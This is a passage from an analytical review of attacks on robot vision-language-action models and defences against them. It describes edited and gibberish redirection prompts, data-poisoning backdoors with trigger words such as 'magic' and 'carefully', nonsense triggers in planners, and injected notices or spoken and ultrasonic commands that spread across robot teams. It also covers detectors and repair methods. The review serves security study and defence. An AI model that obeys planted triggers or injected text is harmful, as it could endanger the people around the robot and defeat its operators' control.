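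The redirection lasted beyond the first movement. The team saved the images from attacked runs and computed what π0.5 would do at each image under each of three prompts: the original prompt, the plain request and the attack prompt. For most of the run, the attack prompt produced movements closer to those from the plain request than to those from the original prompt, especially where the two tasks required different movements.

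### Tests on a physical arm

The tests on the SO-100, the small tabletop arm on which the team also searched for prompts, were more demanding in one respect, because an operator shifted the movable objects by up to about 3 cm and turned them by up to about 15 degrees before each trial. The team adapted π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T to 20 tasks, using 50 human demonstrations per task for each model, and then ran 15 trials of each prompt on each task. An annotator decided from the final camera images whether the robot had completed the original task, the attacker's task or neither. If the operator had to stop the arm, the trial normally counted as a failure at both tasks.

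According to the team, all three models performed the original tasks reliably with the normal prompts, but their success rates collapsed with the edited ones. The paper shows these rates only in a bar chart. As in simulation, the team included only tasks where the robot could do both what the user wanted and what the attacker wanted. The robots had also seen only one wording for each task in training, which probably made them more sensitive to misspellings than robots trained on varied language.

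### An attacker trained to edit instructions

The search by Puthumanaillam and colleagues starts over for every episode, whereas SABER, the trained attacker from Wu and colleagues, can apply what it has learned to new tasks. SABER is a language model with 3 billion parameters that uses tools to find a place to edit and then change a character, replace a word or insert a clause. It can make up to four tool calls and 200 character edits per instruction.

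The attacker first learned from example edits by GPT-5 mini, then by trial and error. In each round of training, it tried several edits on the same task, and a program rewarded it according to

$$R = R_O - \lambda P,$$

where $R_O$ measures how well the edit achieved the attacker's goal, $P$ grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. If the goal was to make the robot fail, $R_O$ was 1 when the robot succeeded with the normal instruction and failed with the edited one, and 0 otherwise. The initial examples were important. Without them, the trained attacker lowered the success of π0.5 by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.7 with them.

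Wu and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of three goals and tested them on six robot models. One lowered average task success by 20.6 percentage points. Another made the robots' action sequences 55% longer, and the third increased constraint violations by 33%. These violations include collisions, excessive force, joints pushed past their limits and abnormally large movements.

The 33% is a weak measure of danger. The simulator counted about 618 violations in an average undisturbed run of 184 steps, or more than three per step, so most of them must be minor or routine. Longer runs also have more time to accumulate violations. Violations rose most on the Goal suite, by a factor of 2.6, and the attacker trained to prolong runs lengthened them there by the same factor. On Spatial and Object, violations hardly changed. Wu and colleagues don't report violations per step, which would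 show whether the robots moved more dangerously or only for longer.

Not all of SABER's edits look almost normal, either. The attacker meant to cause task failure changed 13 characters on average, but the one meant to prolong runs changed 122. "Put the bowl on the plate" has only 25 characters, so that attacker must often have inserted whole clauses. Some of its tools add verification steps or extra constraints, and a robot that takes longer after such an edit may just be following the new instruction. The reward penalised long edits but not changes in meaning.

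Even so, the training made the edits less conspicuous. The trained attackers changed 76 characters on average across the three goals, while GPT-5 mini, using the same tools without training, changed 169. GPT-5 mini lengthened the runs of π0.5 by 37% and increased violations by 25%, nearly as much as the trained attackers did (38% and 27%).

### Ordinary rewordings

Robot models also fail when nobody is trying to attack them. For *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 rewordings of the instructions in the Goal suite and left everything else unchanged. They separately varied how the instruction refers to the object and how it expresses the action, with changes to the action ranging from a different verb to an indirect hint. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that 870 rewordings change only the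 wording of the action, 259 only that of the object, and 2,963 both. The average over all rewordings therefore depends mostly on those that change both.

All seven models tested did worse. The most robust, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, fell from 98.8% to 76.0%, and the least robust, VLA-Adapter, fell from 98.2% to 46.3%. Synonyms for objects, such as "cooktop" for "stove", reduced success the most. When the instruction combined an object synonym with a hint, average success was as low as 30.4%. In 80% to 96% of the failures, the arm took a substantially different path rather than fumbling the grasp, which suggests that the models had often misidentified the task.

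In the only such comparison, leaving the language model part of a robot model unchanged during adaptation didn't make the robot better at handling reworded instructions, even though a language model already knows that a stove can be called a cooktop. Kim and colleagues tested a copy of π0.5 in which only the part that generates movements had been adapted, and its success fell from 78.6% to 39.1% when instructions were reworded. The fully adapted model fell from 97.6% to 71.4%.

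Newer models have the same weakness. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success rates on LIBERO-Para ranged from 51% to 82%. The model that coped best with a broader set of changes, such as different camera angles and lighting, ranked fourth on rewordings, so robustness to visual changes is a poor guide to robustness to rewording.

How much a rewording lowers success depends on how much the model relies on the instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues measured this reliance by giving three models the instruction for a different task in the same scene. Rewordings lowered success only where the models relied heavily on the instruction, which for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 was only the Goal suite. The original OpenVLA relied on its instructions in every suite, and a single rewording cut its success on Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%. Results from Fei and colleagues fit this pattern. With rewritten instructions,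 OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of Object runs but only 53.2% of Goal runs.

Object names seem to matter most. When Li, Tan and colleagues reworded prompts but kept those names, OpenVLA-OFT's success on Goal fell by 10.4 points. It fell by about 33 points with the rewordings in LIBERO-Para, which often replaced the names. This agrees with the patching experiment, where the damaged word named the destination.

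Narrow training data are a likely cause. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited several widely used collections of robot recordings in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* and found that many contain highly repetitive instructions. Li, Tan and colleagues tested the effect of varied wording directly by training OpenVLA further on reworded instructions. Rewording an instruction then no longer lowered the model's success on Spatial, but it still lowered success by 32 points after the same amount of extra training on the original wording.

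*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) presents a method for finding natural instructions that make robots fail. A vision-language model looks at a picture of the scene and writes instructions that the robot should be able to carry out. The ones that cause failures become examples for the next round. To avoid producing only variations on one successful wording, the program generates several batches of instructions each round and chooses the most varied batch.

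Two later projects emphasized variety more. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected different kinds of natural rewordings that cause failures and reused them as training data. Tong, He and colleagues (2026) introduced DAERT, a diversity-aware method, in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*. Promptfoo's AI vulnerability catalogue entry, *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, classes it as a black-box attack and lists π0, OpenVLA and 3D-Diffuser Actor among the affected models. All of this work looks for instructions that make the robot fail, so it doesn't show that an attacker could choose what the robot does instead.

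### Comparing readable edits with gibberish

Readable edits appear to work better than gibberish on the two models where both have been tested. On OpenVLA, the edited prompts succeeded in 91.8% of feasible episodes, while the GCG strings that Li and colleagues tested in *AttackVLA* froze the arm in 79% of trials. On π0-FAST, the figures were 95.6% and 0%.

Counting every episode, including those where one of the tasks wasn't feasible, lowers the redirection attack's success rate on OpenVLA to between 43% and 64%, which drops it below GCG's 79%. On π0-FAST, the same calculation gives 66% to 80%, still far above zero.

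The attacks also had different goals. Putting a bowl on a plate is more complicated than holding still, but it may be easier to cause with text. The model was trained on the task and only needs to be steered towards it, whereas its training rarely required it to stay motionless for a whole run. The searches differed as well, so the higher scores on π0-FAST may come from the better search or the easier goal rather than from the prompts being readable.

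## Can meaningless words be planted as triggers during training?

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can teach it to respond to almost any word, even a meaningless one. Researchers call this hidden response a backdoor. A GCG search looks for text that already works on the model, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the word first and changes the weights so that the model responds to it. The attacker has to get the victim to use tampered weights or training data, and later get the word into the robot's prompt.

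In return, the attacker gets much better control. In Li and colleagues' *AttackVLA* tests, GCG never froze π0-FAST, but a planted phrase made the same model carry out the attacker's entire chosen sequence of movements in 55% of runs.

### Training for two behaviours at once

The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker takes a small share of the training recordings, adds the trigger to them and replaces the recorded movements with the ones the trigger should cause. Li and colleagues write the resulting training objective as a sum of two losses:

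$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\in D_c}\big[\log f_\theta(a \mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde a)\in D_b}\big[\log f_\theta(\tilde a \mid \tilde x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is an image with its instruction, $a$ is the recorded movement, and $f_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that movement. $D_c$ holds the clean recordings and $D_b$ holds the poisoned ones, which are marked with a tilde. The first term is small if the model performs its normal task, and the second is small if it makes the attacker's movements whenever the trigger is present. The two goals hardly conflict, because the model can use the trigger to distinguish the two cases.

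The attacker doesn't have to change the training program. The model learns both its normal tasks and the response to the trigger through ordinary training on the mixed data, so a company that trains on poisoned recordings plants the backdoor itself without knowing it.

A short calculation shows why the share of poisoned data matters. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of otherwise identical examples is poisoned and the model ignores the trigger. The best it can do is give the attacker's movement a probability of $\alpha$ every time, which leaves an average loss of

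$$-\alpha \ln \alpha - (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha).$$

With 4% poisoned data, this is 0.168, and learning the trigger could reduce it to 0. With 0.31%, it is 0.021, so learning the trigger could reduce it by only about an eighth as much, and training may end before the model learns it.

### A word, an object and a second task

Li and colleagues' own attack, BackdoorVLA, uses two triggers together: the word "magic" between asterisks in the instruction and a popcorn container in view of the camera. They poisoned 4% of the recordings and chose the target movements at random from the same LIBERO suite. A run counts as a success only if the robot reproduces the chosen sequence. They also trained copies with only one of the two triggers. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites.

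| Model | Word and object | Word alone | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.35 | 86.35 | 50.35 |
| SpatialVLA | 51.63 | 58.68 | 46.78 |
| π0-FAST | 48.23 | 55.00 | 41.50 |

(These are the averages in the paper's results tables. The first column has a mean of 58.4%, the figure in the abstract. The introduction gives about 43% for π0-FAST, which matches a separate table on poisoning rates.)

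The word worked better alone than with the object on all three models. The gap between word and object was widest for OpenVLA on the Goal suite, where the word alone succeeded in 100% of runs and the object alone in 5.3%. That fits the earlier finding that the text determines the task in that suite. But on π0-FAST the word alone reached only 11.7% on Goal, so dependence on text can't be the whole explanation. The Long suite was difficult for every model. On OpenVLA, the success rate there was 19.2% with both triggers and 47% with the word alone, and Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the small number of recordings per task.

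They also ran BackdoorVLA on the physical Franka arm using π0-FAST, with a blue cube in place of the popcorn container. One tampered copy had learned to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and another to put it on a plate. The triggers worked in 50% of trials on average. Without them, the robot completed its normal task in 60% of trials, so its clumsiness may have limited both rates.

Poisoning less of the data weakens the attack, but it's unclear how quickly. On OpenVLA, Li and colleagues got 61% with 2% of the data poisoned. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, re-ran BackdoorVLA with 1% poisoned and got averages between 10.6% and 17.9% on four models. They also changed the target task, which may account for part of the drop. Their own attack averaged 78.2% with the same share poisoned, but it uses an optimised object instead of a word, and the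 attacker has to control the training process as well as some of the data.

### One word that opens the gripper

A backdoor can also force a single action. In *TabVLA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-OFT to open its gripper in response to a trigger, so that the robot drops whatever it is holding. In the poisoned recordings, they added the trigger to every step where the gripper was closed and changed the gripper command to "open". Later work calls this attack DropVLA.

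In the text-only version, the trigger was the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction. The team added it mid-run, when the object was 9 cm above the table, and counted the attack as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. A clean model met that criterion in 3 to 4% of runs. An attacker would need to edit the instruction while the robot is working.

With 5% of the recordings poisoned, the word worked every time, and the model still completed 98.7% of its tasks without it. With 1.25% poisoned, the word worked 66.67% of the time on average, and with 0.31%, it worked 31.17% of the time. The team trained three copies of the model at each level. The standard deviations (57.3 and 53.1 points) are so large that two copies must have learned the word almost perfectly at 1.25%, and one at 0.31%, while the others barely learned it, if at all. The training set had 432 recordings,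 so 0.31% is a single recording, which was enough to plant the word in one of three attempts.

A red dot in the camera image was more reliable, succeeding at least 98% of the time at every poisoning level. Xu and colleagues conclude that vision is the main point of attack, and *FlowHijack* (2026) also uses visual triggers because robot models seem less sensitive to small changes in text. But in the *AttackVLA* re-run, the word "carefully" had an average success rate of 94.9% across three models, compared with 88.3% for the dot. The results are compatible if a word needs more poisoned examples than a dot. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the data, close to the level at which Xu and colleagues' word worked every time.

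Xu and colleagues also replaced "carefully" with an unnatural token and reported 99.67% success, but this is weak evidence that a meaningless word works, because the dot was present too. When they removed the dot from a copy trained on both triggers, success fell to 1%, which shows that the model had learned to respond to the dot and mostly ignore the word.

The attack has done much worse on hardware. When Li and colleagues tried it on the Franka arm with a blue cube as the trigger, it succeeded in 20% of trials.

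### Nonsense words for robot planners

The best evidence for meaningless trigger words comes from language models that write plans for robots. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) studied a common arrangement in which many robots share one language model on a server. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the shared model to that robot's job. The attacker tampers only with the soft prompt, by supplying poisoned training data or taking part in its training, and leaves the shared model unchanged.

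Their method combines the search for unreadable text with planting:

1. Before the main training, a program looks for two-token words that already make the harmful plan more likely. It adjusts the probability of every token in the vocabulary, using the same kind of smooth approximation as GhostPrompt.
2. The attacker draws several words from the resulting probabilities, adds them to part of the training data and pairs them with harmful plans.
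3. The soft prompt is then trained on two goals at once, like the robot models above.

The team tested seven language models with two trigger words each, and the triggers made the models write every step of the harmful plan in 97.3 to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, the models remained at least 99.4% accurate. In a demonstration on a real robot arm, a request to serve an apple, followed by "herical", one of the trigger words, led to a plan that ended with the robot cutting a toy hand. The team gives no success rate for the physical robot.

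The search matters most when there are many triggers. With ten hand-picked words, the weakest trigger worked 86.7% of the time, and random words that weren't triggers set off the harmful plan 71.6% of the time. With ten words from the search, the figures were 97.5% and 2.5%. Al Nahian and colleagues think hand-picked words have too little in common, so the model learns to react to any odd word in that position. They also argue that using many triggers would make existing scanners less effective, because these look for one dominant link between a word and an output, but they leave testing defences to later work.

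In a separate paper, *PROTEA*, the same group at Binghamton University proposes a defence in which a language model judges whether a finished plan is safe (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). They also built a test set of harmless and malicious plans, with the harm hidden to varying degrees. The judge doesn't need to know the trigger. A step like "cut hand" should be easy to catch, but a harmful sequence of individually reasonable steps will be harder. The defence also requires a written plan, which OpenVLA and similar models don't produce.

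### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

People who download a model normally test it on the tasks it is meant to do. A backdoored model passes because the first half of its training objective rewards doing those tasks well. The copies of OpenVLA with the planted word "magic" completed 92.4% of their normal tasks, compared with the 76.5% that Puthumanaillam and colleagues measured for the untampered model, so someone comparing benchmark scores might well have chosen a tampered copy.

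Testing every possible trigger is practical only if the trigger is very short. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 seconds per run, testing every token would take one simulator about a week, and testing every pair would take about 650 years. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour among ordinary failures. If the trigger combines a word with an object, the model might not respond to the word alone.

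Testing with random words may still expose a carelessly made backdoor. At the accidental trigger rates reported for *MuTRAP*'s own method (2.5% with ten triggers and 1.6% with twenty), a tester who added random words to requests and read the resulting plans would find a harmful one after about 40 to 60 attempts on average, which is few enough to make the test worthwhile. A planner with fewer triggers may produce harmful plans by accident less often, and one clean result is weak evidence that a robot model has no backdoor triggered by a rare word.

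With open weights, a defender can also search for the trigger using gradients. Xu and colleagues tried this for image triggers, looking for a small change to the image that would make the suspect model and a clean one disagree as much as possible, but early trials gave no stable results. A similar search for words could also turn up strings that nobody planted, because GCG can find strings that disrupt even an untampered OpenVLA. To tell a planted word from an accidental weakness, the defender would need a clean copy of the same adapted model, which people who download adapted models often don't have.

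### Detecting a trigger while the robot runs

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance can watch for its effects. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns what the inside of the suspect model looks like during normal runs, without needing to know the trigger or have a clean copy. It makes two checks each time the model computes new movements. One measures how unusual the input tokens are, given those from the previous computation. The other follows the change from one layer to the next,

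$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $H_\ell$ holds the values at layer $\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ is a scaling factor. A small network predicts $\Delta_\ell$ from $H_\ell$, and a large error suggests that the model is processing its input abnormally. Either check can raise an alarm.

The researchers trained the detector on three tasks from the Long suite and tested it on the others, using backdoored copies of OpenVLA-OFT. BadVLA and GoBA are earlier attacks with visual triggers. BadVLA makes the robot fail, and GoBA makes it pick up the trigger object. All figures are percentages of runs.

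| Attack | Trigger | Detected | False alarms | Detected by the input check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | 100 | 0.57 | 100 |
| GoBA | Object | 83.43 | 8.57 | 0.57 |
| DropVLA | Word and red dot | 73.6 | 0 | 15.2 |

The last column matters because the layer check works only after the detector has caught a triggered run on a familiar task. The detector uses that run to choose which pair of layers to monitor. Until then, only the input check is available. It catches at least 95% of triggered runs from each of the three attacks on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks it misses nearly all GoBA runs and most DropVLA runs. An attacker would therefore do best to strike first during a new task.

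False alarms are also a problem if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains a GoBA trigger, a false-alarm rate of 8.57% means about 86 false alarms for every 1,000 runs and, on average, less than one real alarm. The alarm for DropVLA would also usually come too late to stop the robot from dropping the object. It came 5.7 computations after the trigger on average, whereas the gripper opened within about a hundredth of a second in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

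*TMT* reports that the detector caught every GoBA run on a physical arm running π0.5 and raised no false alarms. The published rates imply 60 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. An older, simpler method, which measures how unusual the robot's state is, did equally well, so the test was probably easy.

None of these experiments used a word as the only trigger. DropVLA combined a word with a dot, but results from Xu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both responds mainly to the dot. It is therefore unknown how well the detector would catch a word planted alone.

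In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) look for a small image region that returns the model's internal activity to normal when covered. They report lower attack success with little harm to normal performance, but the method is designed for visual triggers, and a trigger word has no image region to cover. In the tests for *TMT*, the method caught every BadVLA run, but only 18% of GoBA runs (with false alarms in 51% of normal runs) and 0.4% of DropVLA runs.

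### Removing a backdoor by further training

Many users retrain a downloaded model on their own recordings and might hope that this erases any backdoor. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this on their optimised object trigger. After 5,000 steps of training on clean data, the attack still succeeded in 73.4% of runs, down from 86.4%. Normal performance also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the drop in attack success may be because the robot performed worse overall. Clean recordings never show the trigger, so nothing in them trains the model to respond differently to it. The experiment didn't include planted words, and their effect may fade faster or slower.

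Training works much better if the defender can reproduce the trigger. The method in *TMT* uses a frozen copy of the backdoored model as a teacher. The teacher chooses its movements from normal inputs, and a second copy learns to make the same movements both with and without the trigger:

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \pi_\psi(o,u) - \pi(o,u)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde o,u) - \pi(o,u)\rVert^2\Big].$$

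Here $\pi$ is the teacher, $\pi_\psi$ is the copy in training, $u$ is the instruction, $o$ is the observation without the trigger, and $\tilde o$ is the observation with it. With the trigger, success at the original tasks rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three attacks, while success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

This repair requires an example of the trigger, which a runtime alarm could supply. A word would be easier to reproduce than an object, because the defender only has to add it to the instruction. But removing one trigger word may leave others in place, and *MuTRAP* planted as many as twenty in one planner.

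### Checking where weights and data came from

A checksum or digital signature can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, which protects against someone swapping the file on the way. It doesn't help if the publisher trained on poisoned data, and the user of an adapted model has to trust everyone who retrained it as well as the original developer. The check also has to cover every part of the system. In the arrangement that *MuTRAP* attacks, the large language model would pass the check because the backdoor is in the small soft prompt.

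Defenders can look for the poisoning itself by checking the training data. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes a few recordings to a shared collection and never sees the model, which is realistic where many people supply data. Planted words should be relatively easy to find in such a collection. LIBERO has one fixed instruction per task, so "carefully" or "magic" would stand out in a list of all distinct instructions, even if only one recording contained it. An ordinary word would be harder to spot in collections with varied wording, although a nonsense word should still stand out. A defender could also check whether the recorded movements match the instructions. These checks require access to the training data, which Ai2 provides for MolmoAct 2 but many publishers do not.

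A model can have a backdoor even if its training data and the downloaded file are clean. *FlipVLA* (2026) presents backdoors made only by flipping bits, without poisoned recordings, so checking the training data wouldn't reveal them. A checksum would reveal flipped bits in the stored file, but not bits flipped in memory after the model has loaded.

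## How could such a prompt reach a working robot, and what harm could it do?

An attacker who has used a downloaded model to find an unreadable prompt still has to deliver it to someone else's robot. A speech recogniser, planner or camera may change the text on the way. Even a small change can disable an unreadable prompt because it depends on its exact tokens, whereas an ordinary sentence usually keeps its meaning if a word or two changes.

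### Typed and stored commands

An attacker could most directly enter the prompt in the field where an operator types instructions, or add it to the queue where a company stores its robots' tasks. This requires an operator's login or write access to the program that fills the queue. Most software passes text along unchanged, so odd characters usually reach the robot intact, but the tokens may change. GCG searches for a sequence of tokens, which the attacker has to send as text, and the robot's tokenizer then splits that text again. If the search put "bo" next to "wl", the tokenizer may join them into "bowl" and undo the attack. An attacker can use the public tokenizer to check for this and discard such strings.

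Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected their SO-100 arm with typed commands that used misspelt words rather than unreadable strings. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu describes how one typed or spoken sentence got the language agent built into a commercial Unitree humanoid to ignore its restrictions, which let the researchers run their own code with full privileges and take over the robot's computer. The sentence attacked a chatbot-like assistant, not a robot control model.

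### Speech turned into text

A robot that takes spoken instructions can pick up speech from anyone nearby. *VoiceGuard* (2026) points out that the microphone on a wheelchair-mounted arm picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the user's. An attacker can therefore give the robot a prompt without a login, by speaking or using a loudspeaker within range.

*Phantom Menace*, a peer-reviewed paper by Lu, Chen and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, tested this route on a physical Franka arm. The robot received its instruction, to pick up a block and put it somewhere else, through a microphone and the speech recogniser Whisper. The team then sent signals that people can't hear, such as ultrasound, to the microphone. One attack drowned out the user's instruction with noise, and the other added a voice telling the robot to ignore the instruction and not move. The table gives the number of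 successful runs out of ten.

| Model | No attack | Instruction drowned out | Order to stay still added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| π0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| π0-FAST | 10 | 3 | 9 |

The added order stopped OpenVLA-OFT from completing the task, and Lu and colleagues think this is because the model follows language more closely than the others. But they report only whether the robot finished its task, not whether it stayed still. The order may just have confused OpenVLA-OFT, which also failed when Karne and Balaji added harmless reasons. Lu and colleagues also suggest that the two OpenVLA models are more vulnerable because they contain a language model, but π0 contains one too, so that can't explain the difference.

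Plain spoken commands easily reach a robot by this route. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a system on a real robot arm correctly recognised and forwarded about 98% of spoken commands in a test with three speakers. The system acts only on commands that end in "execute", but a bystander could learn this by listening.

Unreadable prompts should work much less well than plain commands when spoken, because speech recognition outputs likely words and drops most brackets, word fragments and stray punctuation. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) turned three malicious commands into synthetic speech and had Whisper transcribe them for a language model that controlled a simulated wheeled robot. One command contained bracketed markers that imitate chat formatting. Whisper turned the markers into ordinary words, and the word error rate was 91.7%. The robot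 still went to the attacker's zone in 29 of 30 runs, because the request remained recognisable. The error rate overstates the damage because it counts punctuation. Another command had an error rate of 16.7% even though only minor punctuation changed. All 30 runs of the first command used the same transcript, so they don't show how often a new recording would work.

A GCG string contains no such request. The misspelt "stove" would fail too, because its extra letter is silent and would be lost in speech. An attacker could restrict the search to real words that Whisper transcribes correctly, but would have far fewer strings to choose from.

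Some newer models skip the transcript. Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, present a version of π0.5 that converts raw speech directly into the model's internal format, with a response delay one third as long. This might make an attack easier because sound varies smoothly. An attacker with the weights could adjust a recording in small steps along the gradient, as with pixels, instead of swapping whole tokens. Nan and colleagues did not test such an attack.

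### Messages from planners and other robots

When a planner writes a robot model's instructions, an attacker can try to influence the planner. The attacker needs access to one of the planner's inputs, such as a task description or a report from another robot. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied how such an attack spreads through a team of robots.

An August 2026 study covers 252 runs in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini controlled one to three robots. At each step, one part of the software divided the job into subtasks, another chose an action for every robot, and a third judged whether the subtasks were complete. The attacker added plain English either to the task description or to what one robot observed, as if the robot had read a notice on the counter. The system had no text recognition, so the researchers inserted the notice's words directly.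 One attack goal was to break a mug and an egg. The other required four steps, ending with a knife inside a closed microwave.

The researchers count 54 of the first 80 attack runs, all with a single robot, as achieving the attacker's goal. They also report the average share of the goal's steps that the robot completed. Those shares add up to the equivalent of only 31.5 complete successes, so many of the 54 must have been partial. The length of the goal made a clear difference when the text arrived as an observation. With the same three styles of message, the robot completed an average of 63% of the steps for the mug and egg, but only 15% for the knife.

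In all five runs with two robots, Alice and Bob, a notice in Alice's observations led Bob to carry out part of the attack, but a notice in Bob's observations never affected Alice. With three robots, a notice in Alice's observations affected each of the other two in 60% of runs, while a notice in the last robot's observations affected neither of the others. In 13 of 30 attacks on teams, the robots did both the assigned job and something the attacker wanted, so an operator who checked only the job would have missed the attack.

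The one-way spread may occur because the model tends to give extra work to the robot listed later. Even when both robots had the notice, Bob took 7.2 of the harmful actions per run on average and Alice 2.4. Nagaraja and colleagues instead argue that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches Bob's notice. That is less likely, because a language model processes its whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer, and the prompt contained both robots' observations.

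Giving each robot its own call to the language model stopped the standard notice from spreading in all five runs. A notice tailored to Bob's task still got him to break the egg in one of five runs, through the robots' shared memory.

Most of these figures come from only five runs per condition, and five successes out of five are compatible with any true rate above about 48%. When the researchers repeated the notice to Alice later in the study, Bob took part in three of five runs instead of all five. In another example, from Dorzhiev, an attack succeeded in all of the first five runs but in only 61 of 100.

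A planner would probably not pass on an unreadable prompt intact to the robot model, because it writes subtasks in its own words. In the kitchen system, another program then replaced those words with one of the simulator's fixed commands. The prompt would get through only if the planner copied it exactly or the attacker controlled the planner. At the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai, compromised physical robots spread attacks to other units, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Those attacks apparently took over the robots' software rather than passing a harmful prompt from one model to the next.

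### Signs, flyers and codes

An attacker using printed text only has to put it where the robot's camera will see it. The best evidence that this works comes from *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on general vision-language models that look at a scene and write a decision, such as "stop", for a vehicle to carry out. UC Santa Cruz (2026) listed the project for presentation at an IEEE conference on secure machine learning.

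The search for an effective sign needs only the model's answers. A program samples phrases and colours, puts the resulting sign into several pictures of the scene, and shifts its sampling towards signs that produced the desired answer. The wording mattered most, but appearance could also matter a great deal. In a simulated emergency landing, signs with plain colours steered a drone controlled by GPT-4o to a crowded roof in 25.5% of cases, while signs with optimised colours did so in 72.75%.

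Burbano and colleagues then printed signs for a small robotic car that had to stop because another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4% of the photographs from the car's camera when there was no sign, 88% when a sign was on the other vehicle, and 93% when a sign was beside the road. The corresponding figures for InternVL, an open-weight model, were 17%, 54% and 42%. The team scored the models' answers to photographs and did not count collisions.

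Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving examples. Many bystanders could not have read them, so they would partly conceal the attack as an unreadable prompt would, although they still worked through their meaning.

VicOne, which sells security products for cars and robots, showed in Taiwan that a flyer could change a robot dog's behavior. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that VicOne had trained the dog to make a heart shape when shown a picture of a smiling woman and to adopt a fighting pose when shown a boxer. When a researcher held a flyer with large bold words about combat and hostility in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its front legs and punched.

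The test used a real robot running a vision-language-action model, so it is closer to the subject than the robotic car. But VicOne chose the model's training and both responses, and the article doesn't give the number of trials. The flyer also covered part of the picture, so without a test of the same flyer with neutral words, it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the text.

Printed words also mislead many vision models in simpler ways. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which uses printed stickers against household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

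None of these attacks used an unreadable prompt, and printing one on a sign would probably not work on a model like OpenVLA. The camera image goes through the vision encoders, so the printed string never becomes the tokens that the search chose. The model would receive it as text only if other software read the sign and copied the words into the prompt. Dorzhiev built such a system, and its text recognition preserved the commands in all five test images, including a blurred one. But the images were computer-made pictures of English sentences. Stray spaces in an unreadable prompt would be harder to recover, and a lookalike letter from another alphabet looks the same in a camera image as the letter it replaces.

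A machine-readable code, such as a QR code, could carry odd characters exactly, because its error correction restores the original data when the damage is small enough, but the robot's software would have to decode it and put the contents into the prompt. *Ninja Codes* (Takeuchi, Imoto and Kato, 2025) shows that a printed code can blend into the surface around it while an ordinary camera can still find it. The paper's codes are designed to track positions, not to carry commands, and there seems to be no published attack that sends a robot model a prompt this way.

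### Shared configuration files

Teams often copy settings files from one another, including task lists and the fixed wording around an instruction. An attacker could add a string to such a file by contributing to a shared repository or by getting into a company's server. Every robot that loaded the file would then receive the exact string on every run. A shared file could therefore be the best route for an unreadable prompt, provided that nobody reads the file closely. A reviewer would probably question a line of gibberish but might overlook one extra letter.

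No experiment covered here has delivered a harmful prompt to a physical robot through a configuration file. iThome mentions related evidence from ordinary software, a proof of concept published in November 2025 for a supply-chain attack on the widely used robot software ROS 2. An attacker who can get a robot's owner to download files might prefer to supply poisoned weights, which give much better control.

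### Does the attacker need an unreadable prompt?

An attacker who can write to the prompt can often just ask for the wrong task in plain language. The models that Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested usually complied with such requests. An unreadable prompt is useful mainly if a filter blocks the plain request, or if the attacker wants a movement that no familiar instruction describes. It can also go unnoticed in messages between machines, which people seldom read. An operator who does read the command would find gibberish more suspicious than a typing error.

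An attacker with deeper access to the system doesn't need a prompt. LeRobot, Hugging Face's software for running robot models, had a flaw in the connection that carries instructions, camera data and movements. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), the software did not check who was sending the data and unpacked it in a way that could run hidden code. Anyone who could reach the connection could take over the computer at either end. Another attack, disclosed in September 2025, used Bluetooth to gain full control of walking robots. The Robot Report calls it "wormable", meaning that it could spread from one robot to the next.

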